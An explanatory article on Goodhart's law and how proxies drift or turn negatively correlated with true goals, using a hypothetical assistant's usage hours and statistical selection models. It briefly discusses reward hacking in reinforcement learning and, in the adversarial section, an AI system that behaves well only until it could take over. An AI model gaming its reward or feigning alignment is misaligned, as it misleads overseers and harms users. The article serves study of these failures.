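# Proxy drift and proxies that become negatively correlated with the true objective

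## Proxies, goals and what it means for them to part

A proxy is a measurable quantity that people use in place of something they want but cannot measure or write down. Universities count citations because there is no formula for being a good scientist. Nobody can compute how much an evening of videos benefits the viewer, so large platforms mostly optimise clicks and watch-time, as El-Mhamdi and Hoang observe in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024). A proxy is useful as long as it correlates with what it stands for. Once people act on the proxy, that correlation can disappear or, in the worst case, become negative.

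The economist Charles Goodhart said at a 1975 conference of the Reserve Bank of Australia that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". He was talking about monetary targets and, according to Radix UK's *Goodhart’s Law and the multiple covid cock-ups*, called his statement a throwaway remark. The version most people know as Goodhart's law comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who said more broadly that once people turn a measure into a target, it no longer measures well.

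Steele explains in *What is Goodhart's Law?* (1999) that the regularities Goodhart had in mind are genuine but depend heavily on the institutions in place when the data were collected.

### The vocabulary

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, start from a system with many possible states. A state could be one user's week or one setting of a neural network's weights. The goal, G, assigns each state a number for how good it really is. When the goal is for people's lives to go well, G is a wellbeing function, W. The proxy, M, also assigns each state a number, and the regulator (their term for whoever steers the system) can base its actions only on M.

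The discrepancy is M − G, the amount by which the proxy overstates the goal. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) uses both M − G and G − M, so it helps to check the sign when reading the papers.

The correlation between proxy and goal is their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations. It runs from −1 to 1 and is positive when states with a high proxy value tend to have a high goal value. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that if the discrepancy is independent of the goal, the correlation equals 1/√(1 + ε²), where ε² is the variance of the discrepancy divided by the variance of the goal. A discrepancy with half the goal's standard deviation gives a correlation of about 0.89. Independence is a strong assumption, and it fails in the example below.

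Optimisation pressure is how strongly selection favours states with a high proxy value. Manheim and Garrabrant model it as a threshold, where the regulator keeps states whose proxy value is at or above the threshold and discards the rest. El-Mhamdi and Hoang express the same idea as the fraction of states kept, so keeping the top 1% by proxy value is more pressure than keeping the top 10%. Evolution applies pressure more softly, by making some states more likely than others.

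### Why wellbeing needs proxies

Nobody observes wellbeing directly. Governments and companies can observe what people earn, what they answer on a questionnaire and how much they use a product, but each of these misses part of wellbeing.

The economists Daniel Benjamin, Kristen Cooper, Ori Heffetz and Miles Kimball discuss the first two in *National Well-Being Indexes and Goodhart's Law*, a post on Kimball's blog. An earlier survey by three of them found that people were more likely to choose an option with a higher income than to expect it to make them happier or more satisfied. That suggests that a single question about happiness or life satisfaction gives too little weight to what money buys. Income statistics probably give it too much, so a government that switches from one measure to the other would probably reverse the error rather than fix it.

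Their argument about targets holds even if nobody cheats. A government with a fixed budget and a policy of maximising life satisfaction will move money towards whatever raises the survey answers and away from things that people value but the answers barely register, which might include education, foreign aid or income support. The indicator rises but becomes a worse guide to what people want, even if it was a good one when the government adopted it. To guarantee that an indicator won't backfire as a target, they write, one must be sure that it cannot rise while overall wellbeing falls. Few real indicators could meet that condition.

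The misweighting can be large. In *What Do People Want?*, Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2025) asked 3,358 people to rate aspects of their lives from 0 to 100, then to choose between small changes in pairs of those aspects, starting from the levels they had just reported. The researchers used more than a million of these choices, covering 126 aspects, to estimate each aspect's marginal utility, the value of one more point. Life satisfaction had only about twice the average marginal utility. Many aspects of family, financial security and health had 5 to 20 times the average, and the health of one's children had 67 times the average.

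These figures have weaknesses. The respondents came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and do not represent the US population. The choices were hypothetical, and people may prefer answers that sound decent, although the researchers' scores for social desirability explained only 15% of the variation. The survey also measures what people would choose, so the result counts against life satisfaction as a proxy only if wellbeing has a lot to do with what people want. Someone who thinks wellbeing is just satisfaction could reply that parents knowingly give up some of their own wellbeing for their children.

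Usage data are easy to collect and arrive every day, but they measure the goal less directly. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI rejects time spent and clicks as measures of success. It says it does pay attention to whether users return daily, weekly or monthly, because returning shows that the product is useful. But people also return to products because they find them hard to stop using.

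The parts of wellbeing also do not move together when people use chatbots, so hours of use cannot be a proxy for all of them at once. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), a four-week randomised study, participants ended up slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less with real people. Every participant had a chatbot, so the season or the holidays could account for both changes. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), with 981 participants, personal conversations were associated with more loneliness but less emotional dependence than open-ended ones, after controlling for time spent.

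### An assistant and its weekly hours

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) defines an AI assistant as an artificial agent with a natural-language interface that plans and carries out sequences of actions for its user. The designers of a hypothetical assistant want users' lives to go well, and they track weekly hours of use as a proxy. At first, more hours mean more help. Later, extra hours take time from sleep and friendships, or turn into the unhealthy dependence that Gabriel and colleagues warn of. Wellbeing therefore rises with hours up to a peak and then falls. The peak was at 10 hours when the designers fitted their proxy.

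As an invented example, let wellbeing be W = 100 − (h − 10)², where h is weekly hours, and let the users in the designers' survey be spread evenly from 0 to 14 hours. The best straight-line fit to the survey is roughly M = 33 + 6h, where M is predicted wellbeing. Its correlation with true wellbeing is 0.86, high enough to satisfy most product teams. At 14 hours, the line predicts 117, but true wellbeing is 84. At 20 hours, beyond anyone in the survey, it predicts 153, but true wellbeing is 0.

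A more careful team would have plotted the whole curve and steered users towards 10 hours rather than towards more hours. Either way, the designers have based their objective on users from one period, and the peak can move after that.

The peak is an assumption. *Type of screen time moderates effects on outcomes in 4013 children* cites Przybylski and Weinstein's study of more than 120,000 adolescents, in which moderate screen time was associated with higher wellbeing than low or high use. *Types of Adolescent Screen Use and Positive Wellbeing* found little support for this pattern. Neither paper is about AI assistants.

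### A correlation belongs to a set of states

The correlation between hours and wellbeing can take almost any value depending on which users one counts, even if the curve stays the same. The table assumes that users are spread evenly within each range.

| Weekly hours of the users counted | Correlation of hours with wellbeing | Average wellbeing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 | +0.97 | 67 |
| 0 to 14 (the whole survey) | +0.86 | 75 |
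| 0 to 20 | 0 | 67 |
| 10.5 to 14 (the survey's heaviest quarter) | −0.98 | 94 |

So the claim that hours are "negatively correlated" with wellbeing is true or false only for a specified group of users. Sign reversal, the point at which a higher proxy value goes with a lower goal value, likewise has to be defined over a specified set of states. The second and fourth rows describe the same survey, but a designer who looked only at the overall figure would not suspect the reversal at the top.

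Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, study reinforcement learning, in which an AI system learns a policy (a rule for choosing actions) by pursuing a numerical reward. They count a reward function as a proxy only if it correlates positively with the true reward over the states and actions that some base policy visits. In one of their cases, a traffic simulator where a few autonomous cars help to regulate the flow, average speed is a reasonable proxy because higher speeds go with shorter commutes under ordinary human driving. Requiring a positive correlation excludes the trivial case in which a designer flips the sign of the true reward. Optimising the result would certainly do damage, but nobody would call it a good proxy that had gone bad. The definition also lets proxy and goal differ by any amount in states that the base policy rarely or never reaches.

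The relevant set may be a stage of training or a group of people. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), high proxy reward correlates with genuine quality early in training, but this link breaks down once outputs leave the familiar region. *PROXIMA* (2026) checks metrics from online experiments segment by segment, because a metric can correlate well overall and still mislead for some users. Selection can even create a correlation. Manheim and Garrabrant construct a case in which two quantities are uncorrelated over all states but positively correlated among the states the regulator keeps.

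### Selecting states and changing them

A designer who wants more of a proxy can either select among existing states without changing them or intervene to change them. Manheim and Garrabrant sort the ways proxy and goal diverge into four mechanisms, partly by this distinction, since two of them need only selection.

If the designers select their heaviest users and study what they do with the assistant, this doesn't change how those users spend their weeks, but sending everyone a reminder each evening can. Someone who chose to spend nine hours presumably had nine hours' worth of things to do, while someone whom reminders pushed from six hours to nine may not have. The curve that the designers fitted to freely chosen hours may therefore not hold for hours that reminders produce. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a planner who builds windmills where a model predicts strong wind. Enough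 windmills will alter the wind, even if the model was entirely correct before they were built.

Product tests combine selection and intervention. A company that tries two versions of an assistant and keeps the one with more hours of use selects between versions, but it also intervenes on every user who then receives the winner. Evidence from existing users is not enough to establish what will happen to those users after the change.

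### Imperfect, useless and harmful

Practically every proxy misranks some states, but that alone is no reason to drop it. In *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, John, Caldwell and colleagues (2023) compare such proxies across neuroscience, economics and ecology, and note that they often fail only partially.

A proxy is useless when increasing it does nothing for the goal. For example, if users start leaving the assistant open overnight, hours of use rise but users are no better off. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this the weak Goodhart's law. A proxy is harmful when increasing it makes things worse, and they use the term "strong Goodhart's law" when the proxy and the goal correlate negatively among the states with the highest proxy values.

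"Worse" can mean worse than with slightly less use or worse than at the start. In the table, wellbeing falls with every extra hour among the heaviest quarter of users, yet that group's average is 94, against 75 for the whole survey. Laidlaw and colleagues compare with the starting point, so in their sense reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward below what the base policy achieved. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) keeps the same test. By that standard, the designers could push every user to 14 hours, where wellbeing is 84, and still report an improvement. The average would drop below its starting value only past about 15 hours. Between 10 and 15 hours, each further hour lowers wellbeing while a before-and-after comparison still shows a gain, so a team that relies on that comparison will notice the reversal late.

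The goal can keep rising even as its correlation with the proxy among the top states fades to zero. Majka and El-Mhamdi describe this benign case, which occurs when goal and discrepancy both follow normal distributions and the goal varies more widely. As the regulator keeps an ever thinner slice at the top, the proxy values inside the slice become nearly equal and can no longer rank its members, but each new slice is still better on average than the last. Designers therefore need to know whether the goal is still rising before they reject a proxy for a near-zero correlation at the top. Majka and El-Mhamdi also use "strong" more narrowly than El-Mhamdi and Hoang do, for cases where the expected goal approaches its minimum.

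## The four Goodhart mechanisms and which of them can reverse the correlation

Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed four ways for a proxy to fail in *Goodhart Taxonomy* (2017), a post on the forum LessWrong. He wrote in MIRI's *New paper* (2018) that David Manheim then helped him expand the post into a more detailed paper.

Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as a collapse of the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy, caused by optimisation. This collapse can make the proxy useless or harmful. They do not classify their mechanisms by these outcomes, but their models are simple enough to work out which outcome each mechanism can produce.

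### Regressional: selecting the error along with the goal

In the simplest model, the proxy is the goal plus random noise, M = G + normal(μ, σ²). The states with the highest proxy values usually have both a high goal value and high noise. Anyone who selects on the proxy therefore also selects for noise, and should expect the goal to be lower than the proxy suggests. In Garrabrant's basketball example, height helps, but the best player when he wrote was only 6 feet 3 inches tall, and a random seven-footer in his twenties would probably not be as good.

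This mechanism weakens the correlation but cannot reverse it. If the goal also follows a normal distribution and is independent of the noise, the expected goal rises linearly with the proxy, with slope Var(G) / (Var(G) + σ²), which is always positive. Suppose the noise averages zero and has half the goal's standard deviation, so that the correlation over all states is 0.89 and the slope is 0.8. Among the top 1% of states by proxy value, the correlation drops to about 0.53. In that group, the proxy averages 2.98 goal standard deviations above the mean, while the goal averages 2.38. The regulator gets less than the proxy value indicates but still does far better than by choosing at random, and keeping only the top 0.1% would raise the average goal value further.

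Garrabrant calls this type by far the most benign and also the hardest to avoid, since it appears whenever the proxy and the goal are not identical. He advises still choosing the option with the highest proxy value and, where possible, finding a proxy that follows the goal more closely. A second proxy with an independent error can give an unbiased estimate of the result. Machine-learning researchers do this when they set aside data for testing.

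The reassuring answer depends on how the error is distributed. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* advises against optimising hard when the error is heavy-tailed, even if it is independent of the goal.

### Extremal: leaving the range where the proxy worked

In extremal Goodhart, selection pushes the system into states unlike those in which people observed the relationship between the proxy and the true objective. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two versions, model insufficiency and change in regime.

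In model insufficiency, one relationship holds everywhere, but the designers have learned a simplified version of it. The paper's formula is M = G(sᵢ) + G′(sᵢ), which is probably shorthand for M(s) = G(sᵢ) + G′(sᵢ)(s − sᵢ), the straight line that matches the goal's value and slope at an observed state sᵢ.

The designers of the hypothetical assistant would make this mistake if they studied only people who use it for about 6 hours a week. True wellbeing is W = 100 − (h − 10)², so these users score about 84, and each extra hour adds about 8 points. The designers would therefore choose the proxy M = 84 + 8(h − 6). At 7 hours, M overestimates wellbeing by only 1 point. At 14 hours, M is 148, but true wellbeing is 84. Beyond 10 hours, more use raises M and lowers wellbeing, so the two are negatively correlated in that range.

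A missing curve reverses the correlation only if the true relationship turns down. If wellbeing levelled off instead, the line would overpredict by more and more, but extra hours would never make anyone worse off.

In a change of regime, the relationship itself differs between regions. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges that read too low above the speeds their makers designed them for, and the relationship between height and wind speed, which changes above the atmospheric boundary layer. Their model has a boundary at the proxy value a:

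G = M + x when M ≤ a, and G = M + y when M > a.

As printed, this changes only the level, so on either side of the boundary one more point of the proxy still goes with one more point of the goal. A big enough drop at the boundary can make the correlation negative across a group of states that includes both sides. If the proxy values are spread evenly and extend equally far on both sides of the boundary, the drop must exceed two-thirds of the width of their range. But a regulator who keeps raising the proxy past the boundary will see the goal rise again. The correlation stays negative among the highest proxy values only if the slope changes too.

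Height probably has such a change of slope. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11 inches, grew so tall because of a pituitary disorder and needed leg braces to walk. Among people whose height comes from such a disorder, the taller ones are unlikely to be the better players. Garrabrant also uses sugar as an example. Our ancestors had little sugar, and eating it was correlated with nutrition and survival, so humans evolved to like it. People who can now get as much as they want eat too much and become less healthy.

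His third example requires only a limit on what is possible. The proxy M and the goal G are positively correlated and both average zero, but states can exist only inside a circle, say where M² + G² is at most 25. The goal can be as high as 4 when the proxy is 3, but only 3 when the proxy is 4 and 1.4 when it is 4.8, and it must be 0 when the proxy is 5. Someone who samples a few dozen states and keeps the one with the highest proxy value will usually do well on both the proxy and the goal, but sampling billions will lead them to the edge of the circle, where the limit determines the outcome and the correlation hardly matters.

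Few ordinary states lie near such an edge, so those that do barely affect the overall correlation, which can look excellent until someone optimises hard. Garrabrant suggests choosing a proxy value that is high but still within the domain where people learned the relationship.

### Causal: when the regulator changes the system

Causal Goodhart requires an intervention, such as building enough windmills to alter the wind. Garrabrant's test is whether the problem goes away when one finds a state with a high proxy value instead of producing one. In his example, a person who wants to be taller notices that tall people are good at basketball and starts practising basketball.

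Manheim and Garrabrant describe three places to intervene. One is a shared cause, X, which raises both the proxy and the goal. If the regulator sets X to its maximum for everyone, X no longer varies, so any remaining correlation between proxy and goal must come from their error terms. For example, scores on two school tests may correlate partly because some pupils are better at taking tests. Training the whole class in test-taking removes some of that difference, so the correlation will probably fall. If training removes all of the difference, the error terms are independent, and nothing else links the scores, the correlation falls to zero. It could also turn negative if pupils have a fixed amount of study time to split between the two subjects. Once they no longer differ in test-taking skill, those who do well on one test will tend to do badly on the other.

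Manheim and Garrabrant write that in this case the outcome need not be worse than with no optimisation at all, but extreme interventions can be less effective than more moderate ones, and pushing further can be counterproductive. They give no formula or data for this. It is plausible in the classroom, where a few lessons in test technique help but a whole term of them takes time from the subject. Their claim is only that extremes *can* do worse, not that moderation is generally better.

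The regulator can also act on an intermediary, a step through which the goal affects the proxy. For example, people get into the habit of opening a helpful assistant, and the habit increases their hours of use. Evening reminders create the habit directly. If reminders alone determined how often people opened the assistant, weekly hours would carry no information about wellbeing, so the correlation would be zero. The last possibility is metric manipulation, where the regulator sets the proxy itself, as when a teacher alters pupils' marks. The marks become useless if the teacher alters all of them and less useful if the teacher alters only some, but the pupils learn no less than before.

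In the intermediary and manipulation models, the regulator's action has no harmful side effects, so the worst result is a useless proxy. Real interventions often have side effects, and a small extension of the model shows what they do. Suppose that each user's proxy value would naturally equal their goal value. The regulator raises the proxy by an amount *a* that varies at random between users, and each point of this push costs *k* points of the goal. Across users, the covariance between proxy and goal is then

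Cov(M, G) = V − k·Var(a),

where V is the variance the goal had before the push. The correlation turns negative once k·Var(a) exceeds V. If each point of push costs half a point of wellbeing, for example, the pushes must vary more than twice as much as wellbeing did, measured by variance.

But if the regulator gives everyone the same push, Var(a) is zero and the correlation remains perfect, even though every user is worse off by k·a. An analyst who looks only at the correlation across users will miss the damage from a uniform policy, such as one reminder schedule for all. The analyst can find it only by comparing these users with users who got no push.

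Mistakes about causes can also do harm when nobody intervenes. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, warns against inferring that two quantities are correlated because both correlate with a third quantity. Height and coordination both correlate with skill at basketball, yet taller people tend to be less well coordinated. A college that wants students with a real interest in their subject might look for those who join study groups, but perhaps students join because they have poor grades and little interest. Even if a proxy and a goal each have a correlation of 0.6 with a third quantity, their correlation with each other can be as low as −0.28. In such cases optimisation doesn't cause the negative correlation, which was there from the start.

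In 2017, Garrabrant could not think of a good AI example of causal Goodhart, because most AI systems did not act in environments where it would be a problem. A company creates such an environment when it uses an assistant to send reminders to its users. Garrabrant advises anyone who intervenes to check first that the proxy causes the goal.

### Adversarial: when other people respond

The remaining type, adversarial, involves at least one other agent with its own goals. The statistical failure is still regressional, extremal or causal, but the other agent brings it about. In a reply to the post *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, Manheim said the paper had acknowledged that this type was less clear than the others and needed further work.

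Manheim and Garrabrant name one version after the social scientist Donald Campbell, who warned that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more they will corrupt it. The regulator's proxy is M_R = G_R + X, where G_R is the regulator's goal and X is whatever else raises the proxy. An agent who knows this selects states by its own metric, M_A = G_A · X, which is high when both X and the agent's goal G_A are high. When the regulator later keeps the states with high M_R, it keeps many with high X, which the agent has already selected to serve G_A.

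Meanwhile, the regulator's proxy becomes a worse guide to G_R, as more of the top-scoring states get there through X. The correlation turns negative if the agent's gains are losses for the regulator. Garrabrant considers this the natural case because both goals depend on the same resources. For example, suppose the assistant's designers promote the third-party add-ons that users spend the most time on. A developer who depends on advertising income can build an add-on that holds users' attention and shows them many ads. Eventually, the add-ons with the most hours of use may be the ones that benefit users least.

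In cobra effects, the regulator deliberately gives the agent a reason to care about the proxy. Manheim and Garrabrant write this as G_AR = G_A0 + M_R, meaning that the agent's new goal is its old goal plus the regulator's metric. The name comes from a story, which they treat as possibly legendary, about British officials in colonial India who paid for dead cobras. People began to breed cobras for the reward, and the number of cobras rose. In the model, the agent finds a cause Y, here breeding, that the regulator took to be constant. While nobody bred cobras, each dead one meant one fewer alive. Once people did, those who handed in the most dead cobras probably also had the most live ones at home, which would reverse the relationship between dead cobras and live ones.

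A reward can also merely make a proxy useless. LessWrong's *Goodhart’s Law* retells the story of a Soviet factory that made large numbers of tiny shoes because officials graded it on the number it produced. Manheim gives a more ordinary example of harm. A teacher notices that pupils who ask questions learn more and announces that the number of questions asked will count towards the grade. Pupils then have a reason to ask questions that hold up the lesson, so the whole class may learn less than before.

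Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish a "non-causal" cobra effect, in which the incentive leads the agent to select harder without changing the underlying causal relationships. For example, a sales team might earn a bonus for signing up customers who will use the assistant a lot, so it looks for people who already have the most empty evenings. The team doesn't change how these people spend their time, but it fills the customer base with people at the high-use end of the curve, where more hours go with lower wellbeing. The correlation can then reverse, but only because the curve already turns down there.

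Remedies for adversarial failure are weak. Manheim recommends imagining how people will game a metric before putting it into use. Keeping the metric secret also helps, but secrecy becomes less effective as people work out why others are rewarded. Putting random weights on several known measures reduces the benefit of gaming them, though people may find this unfair. Garrabrant expects secrecy to work against ordinary employees but doubts it would work against a superintelligent adversary. His most extreme case is an AI system that does what people want only while it lacks the power to take over. People who judged systems by their behavior in training would approve this one along with the trustworthy ones.

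### A goal that moves by itself

Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as a collapse that optimisation causes, so their four types exclude failures caused only by outside changes. Suppose the best amount of weekly use drops from 10 hours to 7 because people's lives have changed for reasons unrelated to the assistant. Over users spread evenly from 0 to 14 hours, the correlation between hours and wellbeing falls from 0.86 to zero, even though nobody has optimised for hours.

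The taxonomy does apply if the optimiser moved the goal. An assistant that makes its users dependent may change how much use is good for them. This is a causal failure, because the designers' own product changed the relationship between use and benefit. If an add-on developer caused the change to exploit the designers' ranking, it is an adversarial failure. Reducing the optimisation may undo harm it caused, but it will not restore a goal that moved for other reasons.

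Manheim's later paper covers more ways that metrics fail. One is that people keep using a measure after underlying changes have made it irrelevant. He recommends scheduled reviews because systems and behaviour change over time. Another is that the goals were never coherent, as when members of a committee want incompatible things. There may be no metric that correlates positively with all of their goals.

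### Does the goal have to fall in the end?

In *The reverse Goodhart problem* (2021), Stuart Armstrong argues that optimising a proxy hard enough need not eventually make things worse, although many people who cite Goodhart's law assume it will. He grants that maximising the proxy raises the goal less than maximising the goal itself would, which is a tautology. But whether the goal rises more slowly and finally falls under strong optimisation of the proxy depends on the proxy and the goal.

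To prove it, Armstrong takes any goal G that eventually falls and constructs a second goal, G′ = 2M − G, where M is the proxy. Wherever G and the proxy roughly agree, G′ roughly agrees with them. When G grows more slowly than the proxy, G′ grows faster, and when G falls, G′ rises more than twice as fast as the proxy.

The assistant's survey shows how little a correlation helps to tell the two apart. The designers' line was M = 33 + 6h, and reflecting W in that line gives the mirrored goal W′ = 2M − W. At 14 hours, the line predicts 117, while W is 84 and W′ is 150. At 20 hours, W is 0 and W′ is 306. Yet because of the reflection, both goals have the same best-fitting line over the survey's range and the same correlation of 0.86 with hours. A plot of the data would distinguish them, since W rises and then falls, while W′ dips for the first 4 hours and then climbs more and more steeply, as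 the benefit of learning an instrument might.

Armstrong also gives more natural examples. Someone who cares about average welfare might use the welfare of the worst-off person as a proxy, or the logarithm of the goal, which grows more slowly than the goal. He concludes that anyone who expects the goal to fall must know something specific about human values, because a fall doesn't follow merely from using a proxy.

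The commenters on Armstrong's post mostly disagreed with him. One argued that two quantities are uncorrelated unless there is a good reason for them to be correlated. A powerful optimiser goes far outside the familiar range, and a correlation observed inside that range is not by itself a good reason to expect one outside it. By default, then, the correlation disappears and the goal falls back towards its average. This argument applies to GDP (gross domestic product, a country's total output) as a proxy for human flourishing. It does not apply when the goal is "twice GDP minus human flourishing", which is how Armstrong built his mirrored goal, because GDP is then part of the goal as well as the proxy.

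This is a good argument that the goal will fall, but how far it falls depends on which outcomes are included in the average. Average wellbeing among the lives people actually lead is tolerable, so a return to it would be disappointing. A return to the average over all the ways a powerful optimiser could arrange the world would be worse, because most of them probably contain no flourishing people. In both cases, the goal falls to its average and then stops responding to the proxy, so the argument does not imply that the correlation stays negative.

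Another commenter read Goodhart's law as a claim about all the proxies one might have picked. On this reading, a proxy chosen only because it correlated with the goal in the past will almost certainly fail near the optimum, even if a few lucky ones succeed. Armstrong answered that G and G′ are about equally hard to define, since the proxy is simple, so complexity cannot explain why everyone expects the bad case. A third commenter compared his construction to target shooting. Someone who aims an inch to the right of the bullseye could always draw a new bullseye where the shots landed, but in real life the target is there before the shots. The commenter thought a slightly wrong aim loses only a few points, and that disaster comes from forgetting a whole dimension. A commenter on Armstrong's earlier post *All I know is Goodhart* similarly objected that his formulas subtract the proxy from the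 goal as if one could observe both directly, when people know the goal only through measurements.

One reply argued that an example from Armstrong's side has limits, because a government that already puts 90% of its effort into helping the worst-off would probably lower average welfare by moving to 100%. Another commenter pointed out that if the welfare of the worst-off person rose without limit, the average would have to as well. Both can be right, since the average falls if helping one person takes resources from others, but keeps rising if resources grow fast enough for everyone.

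A proxy that uses up something else the goal needs will probably become negatively correlated with the goal if it is pushed far enough. For example, a week has 168 hours, and people need many of them for sleep, work and friends, so pushing weekly hours of use high enough must hurt them. A proxy that uses up nothing the goal needs may just stop helping, and occasionally it may become a better guide than expected. One commenter's example was skill at an expert strategy in a game, which predicts a beginner's results poorly but becomes a better predictor as the player advances. This distinction seems the most useful result of the exchange, because a designer can check whether a proxy uses up something the goal needs.

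### Telling the mechanisms apart

The four types often occur together, so more than one row of the table may apply to the same proxy.

| Mechanism | Telltale sign | Can the correlation turn negative? | First remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The top choices are good, but less good than the proxy predicted | No, if the noise is normal and independent of the goal | Find a closer proxy and check results with a second one |
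| Extremal: model insufficiency | Errors grow steadily outside the range of the data | Yes, if the true curve turns down | Stay within the range of the data |
| Extremal: change in regime | Errors jump, or change direction, at a particular proxy value | Yes, but it stays negative at the top only if the slope changes | Stay below the boundary |
| Causal: shared cause | The link weakens once everyone has the same high level of the cause | Yes, if a trade-off is all that still connects proxy and goal | Intervene moderately and measure the goal again |
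| Causal: intermediary or metric manipulation | The proxy rises and nothing else improves | Only if the intervention has harmful side effects | Test whether raising the proxy raises the goal |
| Adversarial: Campbell's law | The top ranks fill up with states that serve someone else | Yes, if that agent gains at the regulator's expense | Imagine how others will game the metric before using it |
| Adversarial: normal cobra effect | After a reward begins, the proxy rises through a channel nobody had considered | Yes | Look for such channels before offering the reward |
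| Adversarial: non-causal cobra effect | People with an incentive bring in ever more extreme cases | Yes, if the goal already falls at the extremes | Reward reaching a set standard instead of the highest value |

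## How hard selection on a proxy can push before it does harm

Random error in a proxy weakens its correlation with the goal but cannot reverse it if the error is normally distributed and independent of the goal. But errors can also be heavy-tailed, which means that enormous errors are rare but far more common than under a normal distribution. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that strong selection can then backfire even if the error is purely random.

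### Keeping the top fraction

El-Mhamdi and Hoang model each option's proxy value M as its goal value G plus the discrepancy. Selection keeps only the fraction α of options with the highest proxy values. They track how the correlation between M and G and the average goal value change among the remaining options as α shrinks.

A correlation of 0.9 between the proxy and the goal over all options means that ε, the discrepancy's standard deviation divided by the goal's, is about 0.48. In all but one of the theorems, the discrepancy is independent of the goal.

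Suppose the designers of the hypothetical assistant have a huge number of candidate versions, whose true benefit to users is spread evenly from 0 to 1. A test scores each version, and the score differs from the true benefit by a random discrepancy. To pass a threshold of m, a version with no benefit needs a discrepancy of at least m, while a version with a benefit of 1 needs only m − 1 and so passes more often. As the threshold rises, the ratio of the better version's chance of passing to the worse version's grows without limit if the discrepancy is normally distributed, stays constant if it is exponential, and falls toward 1 if it follows a power law, so that the better version's advantage disappears.

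### Normal, exponential and power-law discrepancies

When goal and discrepancy are both normally distributed, the correlation between proxy and goal falls towards zero extremely slowly as selection tightens. In the earlier example, it was 0.89 over all options and 0.53 among the top 1%. It is about 0.35 among the top one in a million and about 0.30 among the top one in a billion. The average goal value of the selected options keeps rising, and at one in a million it is 4.4 standard deviations above the mean for all options.

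An exponential discrepancy is memoryless, meaning that once it has passed some size, it exceeds that size by the same average amount, however large the size. So when the threshold is above 1, the best possible benefit, the versions that pass overshoot it by the same average amount whether they are good or bad. Among these versions, the score gives no information about benefit, and the correlation between them is exactly zero. If the discrepancy averages 0.1, the average benefit is 0.90 for the top 10% of versions, the top 1% and the top 0.001%. This is the weak Goodhart's law, in which further selection neither helps nor does harm.

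A power-law discrepancy becomes rarer with size in proportion to x^(−β), where a smaller β means a heavier tail. El-Mhamdi and Hoang require β to be above 3, because otherwise the variance is infinite and there is no correlation to speak of. For a goal between 0 and 1 and a high enough threshold m, they derive the average proxy value of the options that pass, given their goal value g:

E[M | M ≥ m, G = g] = m + (m − g)/(β − 2).

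The second term falls as g rises, so the better options have lower scores. With β = 3.5 and a threshold of 3, a version with no benefit needs a discrepancy of at least 3 to pass. Under this power law, discrepancies above a given size exceed it by two-thirds of that size on average, so the versions with no benefit that pass have an average score of 5. Versions with a benefit of 1 need a discrepancy of only 2. Those that pass exceed it by 1.33 on average, so their average score is 4.33. Among the versions that pass, a higher score therefore goes with a lower benefit, which is El-Mhamdi and Hoang's strong Goodhart's law.

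The good versions still pass more often. At a threshold of 3, a version with a benefit of 1 is 2.8 times as likely to pass as a useless one, so the versions that pass have an average benefit of 0.58, compared with 0.50 for all versions. At a threshold of 10, a version with a benefit of 1 is only 1.3 times as likely to pass, and the average benefit of those that pass falls to 0.52.

The table compares exponential and power-law discrepancies that both have a standard deviation of 0.1. The correlation between score and benefit over all versions is 0.94 in both cases, so the designers could not use it to determine which kind of discrepancy they have.

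| Share of versions kept | Average benefit, exponential | Average benefit, power law (β = 3.5) | Correlation among those kept, power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.50 | 0.50 | +0.94 |
| Top 20% | 0.88 | 0.89 | about 0 |
| Top 10% | 0.90 | 0.92 | −0.24 |
| Top 1% | 0.90 | 0.83 | −0.22 |
| Top 0.1% | 0.90 | 0.68 | −0.11 |
| Top 0.01% | 0.90 | 0.58 | −0.05 |

In the power-law case, the correlation turns negative at about the top 20%, but the average benefit keeps rising until about the top 7 or 8%, where it reaches 0.925. Between those two points, a few versions with huge scores and ordinary benefits make the correlation negative. But the versions just above the threshold are still less beneficial than the group's average, so dropping them raises the average. Among the top 0.01%, the correlation is only −0.05, yet most of the gain from selection has gone. A designer deciding whether to select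 harder should look at the average benefit as well as the correlation.

### A rule of thumb and its limits

For heavy-tailed discrepancies, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest keeping a fraction no smaller than roughly ε, which one can work out from the correlation ρ over all options:

α ≈ √(1/ρ² − 1).

By their figures, if a proxy's correlation with the goal is 0.9, the narrowest group it can safely select is about the top 49%. At a correlation of 0.99, the limit is the top 14%. Safely selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995, and hardly any proxy for a human goal comes close to that.

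Selection can go much further when the discrepancies are normally distributed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that the correlation then holds up well until the selected fraction α is about e^(−1/(2ε²)), which is one option in 50 billion for a correlation of 0.99. So a correlation of 0.99 could permit almost unlimited selection or only the top 14%, depending on the tails of the discrepancy distribution, which cannot be inferred from the correlation.

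The rule is crude even where it applies. It is based on the point where the correlation changes sign for a goal with an upper limit, and designers who follow it may stop selecting long before the average goal value peaks. In the power-law example, they would keep the top 35%, with an average benefit of 0.82, although keeping only the top 7 or 8% would give 0.925. El-Mhamdi and Hoang leave open whether the rule is robust.

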